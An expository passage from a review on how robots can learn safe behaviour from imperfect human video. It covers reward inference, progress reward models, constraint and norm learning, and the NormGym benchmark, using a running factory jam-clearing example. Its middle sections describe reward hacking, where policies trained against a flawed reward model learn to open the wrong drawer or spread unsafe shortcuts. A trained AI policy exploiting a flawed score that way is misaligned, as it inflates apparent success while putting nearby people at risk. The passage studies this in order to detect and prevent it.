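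Unsafe clips can also serve as examples of what not to do. In a cabinet-opening test, Lee and colleagues ran a policy 20 times and got 5 successes and 15 failures. They lowered the score of any training demonstration that resembled the failures, and a policy trained on the 100 best-scoring demonstrations did better than one trained on all 150. Clips of workers reaching into a running machine could be used the same way, or to help train a reward model, but only if someone keeps them and labels them as unsafe.

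## Can a robot infer what people wanted rather than copy what they did?

Filtering aims to remove shortcuts from the footage before a robot learns from it. Another approach keeps the footage and treats what people did as evidence of what they wanted. Someone who watches a colleague drop a carton understands that dropping it wasn't the goal. A robot that could reason the same way might pursue the worker's goal without repeating the mistakes.

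This approach works best on unintended mistakes. Workers who leave the machine running usually do so on purpose, and it is hard to tell from video whether the robot should respect a deliberate choice.

### From behavior to a reward

In reinforcement learning, a developer supplies the reward, a number for how good each action is in each situation. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers a reward that would explain people's behavior. The robot then uses that reward to choose its actions.

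These methods typically assume the demonstrator acts optimally, as Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) note in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*. The jam-clearing clips don't fit that assumption well, because some workers use the switch and others skip it. If all the jams are alike, both groups can be acting optimally only if the two choices are equally good.

Many methods therefore allow for error with a "noisily rational" model, in which people choose better actions more often, but not always:

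P(a | s) = exp(β R(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β R(s, b))

R(s, a) is the reward for action a in situation s, and the sum covers every available action b. The number β measures how reliably people pick the better action. At β = 0 they choose at random, and when β is large they almost always choose the best one. A widely used method, maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, applies the same idea to whole sequences of actions.

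In the jam-clearing example, 70% of the workers use the switch and 30% skip it, so the model gives

β [R(switch) − R(skip)] = ln(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.85

From the clips, a robot can infer only the product of how strongly workers prefer the switch and how reliably they act on that preference. A weak preference followed reliably could produce the same clips as a strong one followed erratically. Either way, a robot that always takes the action with the higher reward would use the switch in every jam, which is better than the workers did.

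The answer changes if the reward can depend on the shift. The product is then ln(620/80), or about 2.05, on quiet shifts and ln(80/220), or about −1.01, on busy ones. The negative value implies that workers prefer to skip the switch on busy shifts. A robot that maximizes this reward skips it in every busy-shift jam, as does the robot that always takes the most common action.

The two robots agree because this model gives the more common of two actions the higher reward. More generally, Kim and colleagues point out that fitting a reward by maximum likelihood tends to favor whatever demonstrators do often, even when it isn't optimal.

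A developer could require the reward to be the same on every shift. The overall figure of 0.85 would then apply, and the robot would always use the switch. But the judgment that being busy is no reason to skip a precaution would have come from the developer, not from the footage. This fix would also fail in a factory where most workers skip the switch overall.

An inferred reward can still be more useful than a copied action. A robot that learned people want the line running again could work out how to pull the carton free with its own arm, even if it couldn't reproduce a person's hand path. But if it inferred that people prefer to skip the switch, that preference would carry over to the robot's body just as easily.

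### Hurry, taste or ignorance

Even if the model fits the workers' choices perfectly, it doesn't explain them. Suppose a worker weighs the risk of an injury against the bother of stopping the machine. Write L for how bad the worker thinks an injury would be, p for how likely the worker thinks it is, and c for the cost of stopping. With β set to 1, the advantage of using the switch is pL − c. The numbers in this table are invented, but they roughly reproduce the behavior in the example:

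| Workers | Cost of an injury (L) | Believed chance (p) | Cost of stopping (c) | Advantage of the switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet shift | 4,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 2 |
| Busy shift, in a hurry | 4,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 5 | −1 |
| Busy shift, less bothered by injury | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 2 | −1 |
| Busy shift, unaware of the danger | 4,000 | 1 in 4,000 | 2 | −1 |

An advantage of −1 means 73% of workers skip the switch, so all three explanations fit the busy-shift clips equally well. More clips of the same kind would not distinguish between them.

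The explanations call for different behavior from the robot. Workers who are unaware of the danger would use the switch if they knew the real odds, so a robot trying to serve their goals should use it. Workers in a hurry may be responding to a quota that their employer would relax to prevent an injury. Workers who are less bothered by injury may be accepting a risk to themselves, but that doesn't permit a robot to impose the risk on people nearby.

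Other evidence could distinguish between the explanations. Hurry would be the more likely cause if skipping fell after the factory relaxed its quota, and ignorance if it fell after a safety briefing. Researchers could also ask the workers. But a company that buys video from thousands of strangers will rarely be able to do any of this.

### Trying to do better than the demonstrator

Several methods try to learn more from imperfect demonstrations by adding an assumption about how people go wrong.

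T-REX assumes that someone can rank the demonstrations from worse to better. Introduced in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019), it trains a network to give each observation a reward r, so that better-ranked demonstrations have higher totals. For demonstrations i and j, the predicted probability that j is better is

exp(Σ r_j) / [exp(Σ r_i) + exp(Σ r_j)]

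where each sum adds up the rewards over one demonstration. A policy then learns by reinforcement learning to maximize the reward. If the network has picked up what makes good demonstrations better than bad ones, the policy can go further in the same direction than any demonstrator did. On two simulated locomotion tasks, T-REX's policies did significantly better than the demonstrations. It also doesn't need action labels, so in principle it could learn from human video.

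What T-REX learns depends on how the clips are ranked. If a safety specialist ranked the jam-clearing clips, T-REX could learn that using the switch is better. If a production manager ranked them by how soon the line restarted, the clips with the shortcut would rank highest, and the robot might look for even faster ways to reach in. If every worker skipped the switch, T-REX couldn't learn from any ranking of their clips that the precaution matters.

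D-REX, from *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019), produces the ranking automatically. It first trains a policy by behavior cloning, then adds increasing amounts of random noise to the policy's actions. It assumes that more noise means worse performance, so it ranks the noisier runs lower. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) argues that performance may not decline so steadily in more complex tasks.

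This assumption is backwards when people share a bad habit. On busy shifts, the cloned policy skips the switch 73% of the time. If half of its choices between the two options become random, it skips 62% of the time, and if all of them do, 50%. The noisiest runs would therefore have the fewest skips, yet D-REX would rank them worst. Based on this choice alone, it would learn to treat skipping the switch as better performance.

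Some methods correct individual actions without inferring a reward. Sagheb and Losey (2025), in *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, assume that people meant to show an action close to the one they actually showed. For every recorded action a, their method considers all the actions a′ within a distance Δ of it. It then trains the policy π to minimize

Σ₍ₛ,ₐ₎ Σₐ′ −π̂(a′ | s) log π(a′ | s)

where π̂ is the policy's own distribution, rescaled to cover only those nearby actions. Minimizing this sum makes the policy choose confidently while staying near the demonstrations. Because a network tends to respond similarly to similar situations, the result is a simpler policy that smooths over scattered errors. At Δ = 0 the method is ordinary behavior cloning, and if Δ is too large the policy drifts away from what people showed.

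Sagheb and Losey had 20 people each spend two minutes steering a robot arm to hit an air hockey puck. The participants sometimes missed the puck or hit it off-center. Robots trained with the new method hit the puck more often than robots trained with ordinary behavior cloning or either of two other methods for learning from imperfect data.

The method assumes that errors are small, like missing a puck that a slightly different movement would have hit. Skipping the switch is too different from walking to it to count as a small error. Sagheb and Losey warn that when demonstrations contain several distinct behaviors, their method will probably learn only one. In footage of busy shifts, that behavior could well be the shortcut. The method also assumes that all the demonstrators are trying to teach the same task, but people filmed at work may not be trying to teach anything.

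Kim and colleagues avoid modeling errors as random. Instead, someone declares a limit ε for each demonstrator, meaning that the demonstrator's behavior falls short of the best possible by at most that much. The method finds every reward that is consistent with this limit:

max_d′ (r · d′) − r · d ≤ ε

Here d is how often the demonstrator takes each action in each situation, r · d is the total reward for behaving that way, and d′ ranges over all possible ways of behaving. The method then keeps only the rewards that satisfy the limits for all the demonstrators.

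Let x be the reward for using the switch minus the reward for skipping it, on a scale from −1 to 1. Suppose the true value is 0.5. Busy-shift workers skip the switch 73% of the time, so their average reward falls short of the best possible by 0.73 × 0.5, or about 0.37. A realistic limit on their shortfall would be around 0.4. With that limit, x can be anything from −1 to about 0.55, so a robot can't tell from the clips whether using the switch is better than skipping it.

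We can add a group of careful workers who skip the switch only 2% of the time, with a declared limit of 0.01. If skipping were better, these workers would be choosing wrong 98% of the time, so x can't be below about −0.01. Together, the two bounds put x between −0.01 and 0.5, which nearly settles the question in favor of using the switch.

The method depends mostly on the declared limits. If someone mistakenly gave the busy-shift workers a limit of 0.1, the method would exclude the right value of 0.5. Kim and colleagues prove that enough varied demonstrators can reveal the right rewards even if none of them is close to optimal, but only if the declared limits never rule those rewards out. The method can therefore handle a shared bad habit only if somebody already knows roughly how bad the habit is. Kim and colleagues tested it in a grid world and on language models, not on robots.

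### Scoring video by progress

A more common approach in current robotics is to train one reward model for many tasks. Given a video and an instruction, the model estimates how much of the task is done. The survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that many of these models learn from the order of frames in successful demonstrations, on the assumption that later frames are closer to completion.

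ReWiND is a clear example. For a successful video with T frames, its target at frame t is t/T, so the score should rise steadily from 0 to 1. Developers also make artificial failures by altering successful videos, for example by playing part of them backward. If r is the model's score on the original and r⁻ its score on the altered version, training minimizes

Σₜ [(rₜ − t/T)² + (rₜ⁻)²]

Other models reach a score differently:

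- **GVL** asks a general vision-language model how complete the task is in each frame. It shuffles the frames first, so that the model can't simply give later frames higher scores.
- **Dopamine** compares an earlier and a later view of the scene and estimates how far the robot has moved toward or away from the goal.
- **Robometer**, which Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) introduced in *ROBOMETER*, predicts progress and success, and also learns which of two videos does the task better. Its training data include human videos as well as robot recordings.

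These models don't treat an action as good just because it is common, but time-based labels have a similar weakness because they give full credit to any video that ends in success. Suppose a careful worker clears the jam in 25 seconds, 10 of them spent switching off the machine, and a careless worker does it in 15. Both videos end with a score of 1, but the careless worker's video reaches it 10 seconds sooner. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Robometer's published recipe for reinforcement learning also subtracts from the robot's reward for every step it takes. Walking to the switch would therefore lower the robot's total reward.

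Developers already apply such labels to human footage. In *Event2Reward*, Nie, Fan and colleagues (2026) pretrained a reward model on about 20,000 hours of robot demonstrations and videos of people handling objects, using time as the measure of progress. If people in those videos took successful shortcuts, the labels counted those shortcuts as progress.

### How well do the scores match human judgment?

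The most direct test of these models is in *Position: Good Embodied Reward Models Need Bad Behavior Data* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026). It uses recordings from RoboArena, a project in which people at several sites run different policies on the same robot from similar starting positions. The human evaluator scores every attempt from 0 to 100, and for some pairs of attempts also writes down which was better and why.

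Tian and colleagues selected 723 tasks with two to six attempts each. They scored the videos with ReWiND, Dopamine and a version of GVL that used GPT-5, and added up the scores over each video. For every pair of attempts that the evaluator had scored differently, they checked whether each model's totals put the two in the same order. Guessing would be right half the time.

The three models matched the evaluators on 72% to 77% of the pairs for picking and placing objects. Agreement fell to the low or middle 60s for turning objects and for pouring, and to 52% to 62% for tool use, such as wiping a whiteboard. The tool-use figures are less certain because there were only 47 of those tasks, compared with 427 pick-and-place tasks. Adding up scores over a video can favor longer attempts, which may account for some of the disagreement.

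Two examples show how the models went wrong. In one, a robot had instructions to lift a lid and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models gave high scores. In the other, a robot was pouring nuts onto a plate, and the scores from GVL and ReWiND kept rising while nuts spilled over the side. Tian and colleagues chose these examples as illustrations, so the examples don't show how often such errors occur.

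All of these videos showed robots, and the evaluators judged overall performance rather than safety alone. The study therefore doesn't measure how a reward model would score a person who takes a shortcut. A shortcut that a person performs smoothly may be harder to detect than a robot's spill, because nothing visibly goes wrong.

### Does showing the models failures help?

Tian and colleagues blame the training data. Most robot datasets contain mainly successful demonstrations, because researchers remove the failures or never release them. To test whether failures would help, Tian and colleagues gave GVL three kinds of example in its prompt, without retraining it.

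Written descriptions of common failures made little difference. Adding videos of real failures improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks, where the failures were obvious, such as grabbing the wrong object. For the hardest tasks, GVL also needed examples of how the score should change from frame to frame during a failure, which improved accuracy by about 10% even on pouring and tool use.

The researchers had no frame-by-frame scores from humans, so they used GVL to score the same pair of videos 10 times. They kept a set of scores that ranked the pair as the human had, and used the scores for the worse video as the example. The written descriptions given to GVL came from evaluators' comments on the same tasks, so they covered what tended to go wrong in each one. The gains might be smaller for failures that nobody had noticed yet.

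Tian and colleagues call on companies and laboratories to release data on their robots' failures, generate artificial failures, run more physical tests at more sites and build better benchmarks for reward models. This would be expensive. A language model can produce thousands of bad answers at almost no cost, but a robot has to act out its failures on real hardware, and some are dangerous. Simulators still model liquids, soft objects and rare accidents poorly. Partly for these reasons, they mainly want developers to keep data on the failures that already happen in ordinary work.

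Human video has the opposite problem: it probably contains plenty of bad behavior, but nobody has labeled it.

Critics could reply that the real problem is what the camera can't record, such as force, sound or touch. Tian and colleagues answer that their human evaluators judged the videos correctly without that information. This answer is good for spilled nuts but weaker for the packaging machine. If the video doesn't show whether the power is on, a human reviewer can't tell either, and more examples of failure won't help.

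Newer reward models do learn from failures. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues tested three versions of one such model, Robometer, on robots and scenes it had not seen. They measured how well its scores ranked failed, mediocre and successful attempts, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The version that learned only to predict progress scored 0.31. Learning to compare videos as well raised this to 0.54, and adding failed attempts to the training raised it to 0.64.

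Nie and colleagues went further. They started from about 100,000 robot recordings and marked when progress within each attempt stalled, reversed or recovered. If a robot drops a cup and picks it up again, their model, Event2Reward, learns to score the moments between the drop and the recovery lower than those before or after. With 30 minutes of training on real robots, policies that used Event2Reward succeeded 60.0% of the time on three insertion tasks, compared with 37.8% for policies that used Robometer.

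Neither kind of failure label would apply to the shortcut at the packaging machine. The worker who skips the switch still clears the jam, so the attempt counts as a success. Skipping the switch also doesn't undo any progress, as dropping a cup does.

Independent tests suggest this is a real gap. In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested 27 evaluators, including recent general-purpose models, on 1,117 videos of real robots. Some judged finished attempts well. When several attempts at a task differed in how much the robot completed, GPT-6.1 Sol's final scores identified the most complete one at least three quarters of the time.

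Judging progress moment by moment was much harder. When GPT-6.1 Sol compared pairs of frames, it detected only 36% of the moments when the robot lost progress, and about two thirds of the losses it reported were false alarms. The hardest cases were broken constraints, such as putting an object in the wrong place or skipping a required earlier step. On these, most of the models did worse than a rule that always answers that progress is rising. Switching off a machine before reaching in is this kind of required step. Liang, Lin and colleagues also found that none of the models could report when the camera view didn't show enough to judge.

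### Training against a flawed score

A reward model that makes occasional mistakes may be good enough for sorting videos. Reinforcement learning needs a more accurate one, because training pushes the policy toward whatever raises its score, including behavior the reward model mistakenly scores too high.

Luo and colleagues tested a robot that had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. Before reinforcement learning, it opened the middle drawer in 17.2% of simulated attempts and a wrong one in 14.1%. Training with Robometer's scores raised success by 10.2 percentage points, but it also raised wrong-drawer errors by 10.9 points. When they trained the same policy with the simulator's record of whether the middle drawer was open, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer errors by only 1.6, an increase within the margin of error.

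The same thing happened on a real robot arm. The rate of wrong-drawer errors was 8.3% before the extra training, 24.2% after training with Robometer and 10.0% after training with the simulator's record. The success rate rose in both cases, so a developer who looked only at that would have thought Robometer was working.

Training could make the robot open the wrong drawer more often even if Robometer scored this no higher than opening the right one. An outcome becomes more common if it scores higher than the outcomes it can replace. Most of the robot's failures achieved almost nothing and got low scores, while opening the wrong drawer looked like progress and scored higher. Training therefore replaced useless attempts with openings of both the right and wrong drawers.

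A successful shortcut could spread in the same way. Suppose a robot at first clears 35% of jams with the power off, clears 15% with the machine running and fails on the other 50%. If the reward model scores both kinds of success equally, training could replace the failures with both kinds in the same proportion. The robot would then clear every jam, 70% of them safely and 30% with the machine running. Training would have doubled both its success rate and the number of times it reached into a running machine.

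Luo and colleagues' explanation also lets developers check for problems before training, by scoring the untrained policy's attempts and seeing whether an unwanted outcome scores above the average of the outcomes it could replace. The check predicted correctly in all nine studies where Luo and colleagues tried it. For the packaging machine, developers could stage a few shortcuts with the power safely disconnected and see how the reward model scores them.

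They also found a fix for the drawer problem. Before scoring a video, they redrew its frames so that every object not mentioned in the instruction stayed in its original position. Opening the wrong drawer then no longer looked like progress, and training with these scores raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer errors by only 1.9.

This fix could backfire at the packaging machine. If the instruction is just to clear the jam and doesn't mention the switch, the redrawn video would show the switch still on, and the robot would get no credit for turning it off. To avoid this, the developer would have to mention the switch in the instruction, which means already knowing the precaution the robot was supposed to infer.

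## Can a robot learn a rule from people who often break it?

Reward inference estimates what people wanted to achieve. Other methods infer the rules people were supposed to follow, which is difficult when people often break them. In the jam-clearing example, 30% of the workers reach into the packaging machine without switching it off. The clips would look the same whether the factory has a rule against this that workers often ignore or has no such rule.

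### What people do and what others expect of them

The psychologists Robert Cialdini, Raymond Reno and Carl Kallgren argued in 1990 that descriptive norms (what people usually do) and injunctive norms (what they approve or disapprove of) influence behavior separately. *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* (Olson and Forbus, 2022) recounts their experiments, in which people littered more in places that were already littered. Litter on the ground shows that other people litter, but doesn't make littering acceptable.

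In *The Grammar of Society* (2005), the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri explains how a rule can survive while people ignore it. She argues that people follow a social norm on two conditions: they expect enough others to follow it, and they believe others expect them to. A worker who sees her colleagues skip the switch may skip it too, even though she knows she is supposed to use it.

Olson and Forbus built a system that learns norms from sentences. Each record has one slot for how common a behavior is and another for whether it is permissible. Cheating, for example, can be both common and impermissible. For a busy shift at the packaging machine, the record could list reaching in as "often" and "impermissible".

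Video shows how often people do something, but it gives only indirect evidence of what others expect, such as a supervisor pointing at the switch, a worker apologizing, a warning sign on the machine, or someone who starts to reach in, stops and goes back.

A lack of reaction to a behavior is hard to interpret. Olson and Forbus give the example of a child who sees another child throw peanut shells on a restaurant floor. Nobody objects, so the behavior seems to be allowed, but the child can't tell whether it is optional or expected. In factory footage, a lack of reaction could also mean that nobody else was nearby.

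Many collections lose these signs of correction. Egocentric-100K has no sound, so any shouted warnings are missing. HubEgo-100K removes other people's faces, which would remove disapproving looks. The industry demonstrators in EgoVerse were told to avoid corrective motions. When someone films chores alone at home, nobody else is there to correct them.

### Finding the limit people respected

Inverse constraint learning infers constraints, which are limits that behavior must respect even when breaking them would bring more reward. The method usually starts with a known reward and looks for a limit that explains why people passed up some of that reward. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) used an early version of this idea. If a safe demonstrator takes one path when another would have brought more reward, the other path must be unsafe.

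Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, describe the standard procedure as two alternating steps. The inner step trains a policy π̂ to earn as much reward as the current estimate of the constraint allows:

π̂ = argmax_π J(π, r), subject to J(π, ĉ) ≤ κ

The outer step revises the constraint to separate that policy from the demonstrators as sharply as possible:

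ĉ = argmax_c [J(π̂, c) − J(π_D, c)]

Here r is the reward, ĉ is the estimated constraint, and π_D is the demonstrators' behavior. J(π, c) is the average total cost that c assigns to a policy, and κ is the maximum cost the policy may incur.

Suppose all 1,000 workers had used the switch, and the reward favors restarting the line quickly. With no constraint yet, the policy reaches in with the power on. The outer step then identifies this as something the policy does and the workers don't. Once that behavior is penalized, the inner step produces a policy that uses the switch. The policy now behaves like the workers, so the procedure stops.

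Other limits would fit the same clips. If every worker pulled the carton out with her right hand, the method could also forbid using the left. Kim, Swamy and colleagues point out in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (2023) that these methods tend to forbid everything the expert didn't do. Their remedy, which they tested in simulation, is to use demonstrations of several tasks that share a constraint. For instance, a kitchen robot shouldn't break a plate whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. If workers use their left hands in another task, a ban on left hands no longer fits the demonstrations.

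### What 300 violations do to the method

These methods usually assume that demonstrators never break the rule. If that were true, the 300 clips of workers reaching into a running machine would show that no rule forbids it.

*Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* (Oren and Meneguzzi, 2020) describes an algorithm that infers what someone is trying to do, then generates other plans that would achieve the same goal. It treats anything that appears in those plans but not in people's behavior as possibly forbidden. But once someone does something, the basic algorithm permanently marks it as not forbidden. It also starts with a list of every possible obligation and crosses off any that someone fails to meet. A single clip of someone reaching into a running machine would therefore remove both the ban on doing so and the duty to switch the machine off first. The paper also describes an extension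 that can handle violations.

Another option is to allow some violations. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) limits the average amount of violation, because no one can rule out violations in an unpredictable environment. The limit is hard to choose. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) note in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* that some methods let the policy violate the constraint as much as the demonstrators did.

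For the packaging machine, that would be an allowance of 300 skips per 1,000 jams. A robot that maximized its reward would use the whole allowance where saving time was worth most. The footage contains exactly 300 busy-shift clips, so this robot would skip the switch in every busy-shift jam and never on quiet shifts. It would behave just like the robot that copies the most common action.

### Order, bodies and detours

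Some rules would be hard to learn even from workers who always obeyed them. "Switch off before reaching in" is a rule about order. If the camera doesn't show whether the power is on, a hand inside the machine looks the same either way, so no limit on the current image can express the rule. *ILCL* (2025) learns constraints in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "A must happen before B". This suits the packaging machine better, but the method learns from demonstrations that respect the constraint.

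Qadri and colleagues found a problem with moving constraints from one body to another. They proved that, under idealized conditions, inverse constraint learning recovers every situation from which the demonstrator could no longer avoid failing, rather than the failure alone. For someone driving through a forest, the learned constraint covers the trees and any combination of position and speed that makes a crash unavoidable.

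That boundary depends on who is moving. Suppose a worker can stop her hand within 5 cm and a robot needs 20 cm to stop its arm. A limit learned from the worker would let the robot move at full speed until it was 6 cm from a blade, too close to stop in time.

People also avoid places for reasons unrelated to safety. Yang and Sibai warn that if an expert departs from the expected behavior but stays safe, the method may treat the places the expert avoided as forbidden. For example, if a worker always walks around the far side of a table to chat with a colleague, the method could classify the near side as dangerous.

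### Learning with and without unsafe examples

Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, developed a method called CF-KKT that imagines violations instead of observing them. It first learns from the demonstrations how actions change the situation. Then it takes a short stretch of a demonstration, alters the actions slightly and predicts what would happen. It treats the altered version as forbidden if its predicted reward, including an estimate of what would follow, is higher:

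Ĵ(altered) − Ĵ(demonstrated) > 0

The reasoning is that an ideal demonstrator would have chosen the better option if the rules allowed it. Training also pushes the constraint toward one under which the demonstrations are the best allowed behavior.

In four simulated mazes, the forbidden areas that CF-KKT learned overlapped with the true ones by 0.71 on average, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.43 for ICSDICE, the main method compared. In five harder simulated tasks, policies trained with CF-KKT's constraints committed 35% to 97% fewer violations than those trained with ICSDICE's, but earned less reward on some tasks. CF-KKT learned the constraints from 50,000 steps of expert behavior, while ICSDICE also had 200,000 steps from policies that might have broken the rules.

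The jam-clearing clips don't meet CF-KKT's assumptions. Some workers break the rule, and the careful ones don't do everything as fast as the rule allows. If the careful workers walked slowly to the switch, the method could infer that walking there quickly was forbidden.

A developer could ask someone to point out violations instead of assuming that the people in the videos follow the rule. In *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, Papadimitriou and Brown (2024) infer constraints from demonstrations that a person has sorted into ranked groups. The groups can reflect different degrees of violation, and nobody has to compare every pair of demonstrations.

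Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2026), in *OSIL*, ask for even less. Their method uses a small set of bad examples and a larger, mixed set in which nobody has marked the violations. A cost model learns to give the bad examples higher total costs by comparing pairs of recordings, much as T-REX learns rewards from ranked demonstrations. The policy then minimizes

−log π(a | s) + α Q(s, π(s))

The first term is ordinary behavior cloning. In the second, Q is the policy's expected future cost, and α is the weight on that cost.

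A safety specialist could mark 50 of the 300 careless clips, and each could be compared with a clip chosen at random from all 1,000. The marked clip would be worse 70% of the time and equally bad 30% of the time. Because it would never be better, the model could learn from these comparisons without anyone finding the other 250 violations.

Burnwal and colleagues tested OSIL on six simulated tasks, three with speed limits and three that involved moving around hazards. With 50 bad examples per task, OSIL did nearly 2.8 times better on safety than the best rival method. On one navigation task, its performance declined gradually as they cut the number of bad examples from 50 to 5. It also declined as they mislabeled more examples, though OSIL still beat its rivals when 20% were mislabeled.

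The bad examples need to succeed at the task. When Burnwal and colleagues used examples that were both unsafe and unsuccessful, none of the methods learned to behave safely. This limitation matters less for shortcuts because they usually succeed at the task.

Using OSIL on human video would be harder. The method needs an action for every moment, so developers would have to supply pseudo-actions. Burnwal and colleagues tested it only on simulated agents. The cost model scores one moment at a time, so it would have to penalize the worker for heading straight to the jam. OSIL can learn to avoid only the kinds of violation that someone has included among the bad examples.

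### Treating rules as shared expectations

People can infer a rule even after seeing someone break it. Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, showed 200 people in the United States short illustrated stories. In one, a diner leaves a tray on the table instead of returning it, and another diner sees this. Participants then thought a tray-return norm was less likely to exist. If the other diner asked for the tray to be returned, they thought the norm was more likely again. A story about littering produced the same pattern.

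Tan and Ong compared these answers with models in which an action can result from a norm, a personal desire or both. The three models that included both norms and desires predicted people's judgments well, with correlations between 0.83 and 0.98. A model with norms but no desires did much worse, with correlations of 0.38 and 0.46. Including desires helps because the model can then account for a violation by allowing that Bailey may know the norm but not want to walk across the room.

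*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Tan, 2024) applied a similar idea to simulated agents. The agents collect apples and must keep a river clean so the apples grow back. Possible norms include prohibitions, such as not taking apples from someone else's territory, and obligations with a deadline, such as cleaning the river within 20 steps once it is more than 30% polluted.

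Each agent assumes that the others share a set of norms N while pursuing their own interests. After seeing their actions, it updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule:

P(N | actions) ∝ P(actions | N) P(N)

Behavior that goes against self-interest is strong evidence for a norm. An agent that walks around ripe apples in a neighbor's territory is probably following one. Oldenburg and Tan report that agents learned norms this way with orders of magnitude less experience than earlier methods that learned by trial and error from sanctions. The norms also persisted as newcomers replaced experienced agents.

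In this framework, a norm can still exist if agents break it in up to a fraction ε of cases. If ε were 0.3, the 300 skips would no longer rule out a norm at the packaging machine.

Walking to the switch takes time, which is some evidence that the 700 careful workers are following a rule, but they might do it without one because it also protects their hands. Precautions that mainly protect other people, such as mopping up a spill at the end of a shift, should be easier to recognize as norms.

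### What a few reprimands can reveal

Suppose that, before watching the clips, we think the factory is equally likely to have a rule that workers often break or no rule at all, and that workers would skip the switch 30% of the time in either case. The 300 skips then fit both explanations equally well, as would 300,000 skips in a million clips. Counting skips therefore leaves the probability of a rule at 50%.

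Now suppose the footage also shows how bystanders react. All the numbers here are invented. If the rule exists, 2% of skips lead to a visible reprimand. If it doesn't, something that looks like a reprimand still follows 0.1% of skips, perhaps because a supervisor is annoyed about something else. Seeing k reprimands among the 300 skips multiplies the odds that the rule exists by

(0.02 / 0.001)ᵏ × (0.98 / 0.999)³⁰⁰⁻ᵏ

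| Visible reprimands | Probability that the rule exists |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3% |
| 1 | 6% |
| 2 | 57% |
| 3 | 96% |
| 4 | 99.8% |

Three reprimands settle whether the shortcut breaks a rule, which no number of clips without a reprimand would do. The calculation assumes the reprimands are independent. If all three came from one supervisor who personally disliked the shortcut, they would be much weaker evidence.

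The zero in the first row is informative only if the camera would have captured a reprimand. In footage without sound or faces, a real reprimand might be no easier to spot than a false one. Both rates would then be about 0.1%, and seeing no reprimands would leave the probability at 50%.

Oren and Meneguzzi note that learning from sanctions works well when people regularly break a rule and others punish them for it, but poorly when nearly everyone complies. A rule that workers often break might therefore be easier for a robot to learn than one they almost always follow.

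Reprimands can also enforce unsafe behavior. If a supervisor scolds workers for walking to the switch while cartons pile up, a robot would correctly infer that people at this factory disapprove of using the switch. An injunctive norm is what people demand of each other, which may not be safe.

### A newcomer among strangers

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models can learn unfamiliar rules from other agents' behavior and sanctions. The model enters a simulated place, such as a café or clothing store, with 5 to 9 other agents and a hidden rule. The 50 rules are deliberately arbitrary, so the model can't rely on what it already knows. They cover where agents may go, how they must move, how they queue and how they share seats. Agents are always physically able to break a rule, but a red X then appears on the offender for everyone to see.

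The newcomer has 200 steps to work out the rule, and at least one other agent breaks it during that time. The researchers then test the newcomer in new situations, where it succeeds only if it completes its task without ever breaking the rule.

| Newcomer | Success in the familiar layout |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the rule | 90.7% |
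| Best human result for each rule | 88.0% |

The human figure covers 25 of the rules and shows that they can be learned, but it doesn't measure how well an average person would do. The models struggled mostly with the rules, since Claude Opus 5 averaged 95.7% on the tasks themselves.

The models learned most from their own violations, less from other agents' violations, and almost nothing from watching others comply. In one episode, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly believed that agents had to keep their distance from members of other groups. It saw 173 moves break this supposed rule without a sanction, but revised that belief only after receiving a sanction itself.

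This is a serious weakness in learning from human video, which shows only other people's behavior. A robot that has to break a rule to learn it could safely break one about seating in a café, but not one about operating a packaging machine.

Li and colleagues took eight rules that GPT-5.6 Sol had learned perfectly and gave all the other agents an unrelated habit that nobody punished. The model never identified the habit as the rule, though its success fell on two of the eight. This suggests it could often distinguish common behavior from required behavior, at least when violations led to clear sanctions.

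Real workplaces are less clear than NormGym, where sanctions are public and immediate and each place has one fixed rule. On the other hand, a capable model probably wouldn't have to learn from scratch that people should switch off a machine before reaching into it. Arbitrary rules are a better test of how a robot would pick up the customs of a particular household.

Fine-tuning a small model on some of the rules helped only a little when Li and colleagues tested it on other rules from the same families. Its success rate rose from zero to 13.7% at best, and it still learned almost nothing from watching others.

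### Different places, different rules

A rule that is right in one place may be wrong or unimportant in another. Ahmed, Akash and Begum (2026) point out in *To Do or Not to Do* that spilling liquid is a serious hazard in an older person's home but may matter less in a factory. They argue that this makes safety constraints harder to extract from demonstrations. Factory footage might show workers stepping over a puddle, and a robot that learned from them could leave water on a kitchen floor where someone unsteady is about to walk.

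A robot can ask people about local rules. In *What am I allowed to do here?*, Ayub and Wagner (2020) drove a Pepper robot to ten places on a university campus, including libraries, kitchens and offices. At each place, the robot could ask up to three yes-or-no questions about what it was allowed to do. It learned, for example, that it could talk loudly in a kitchen but not in a library.

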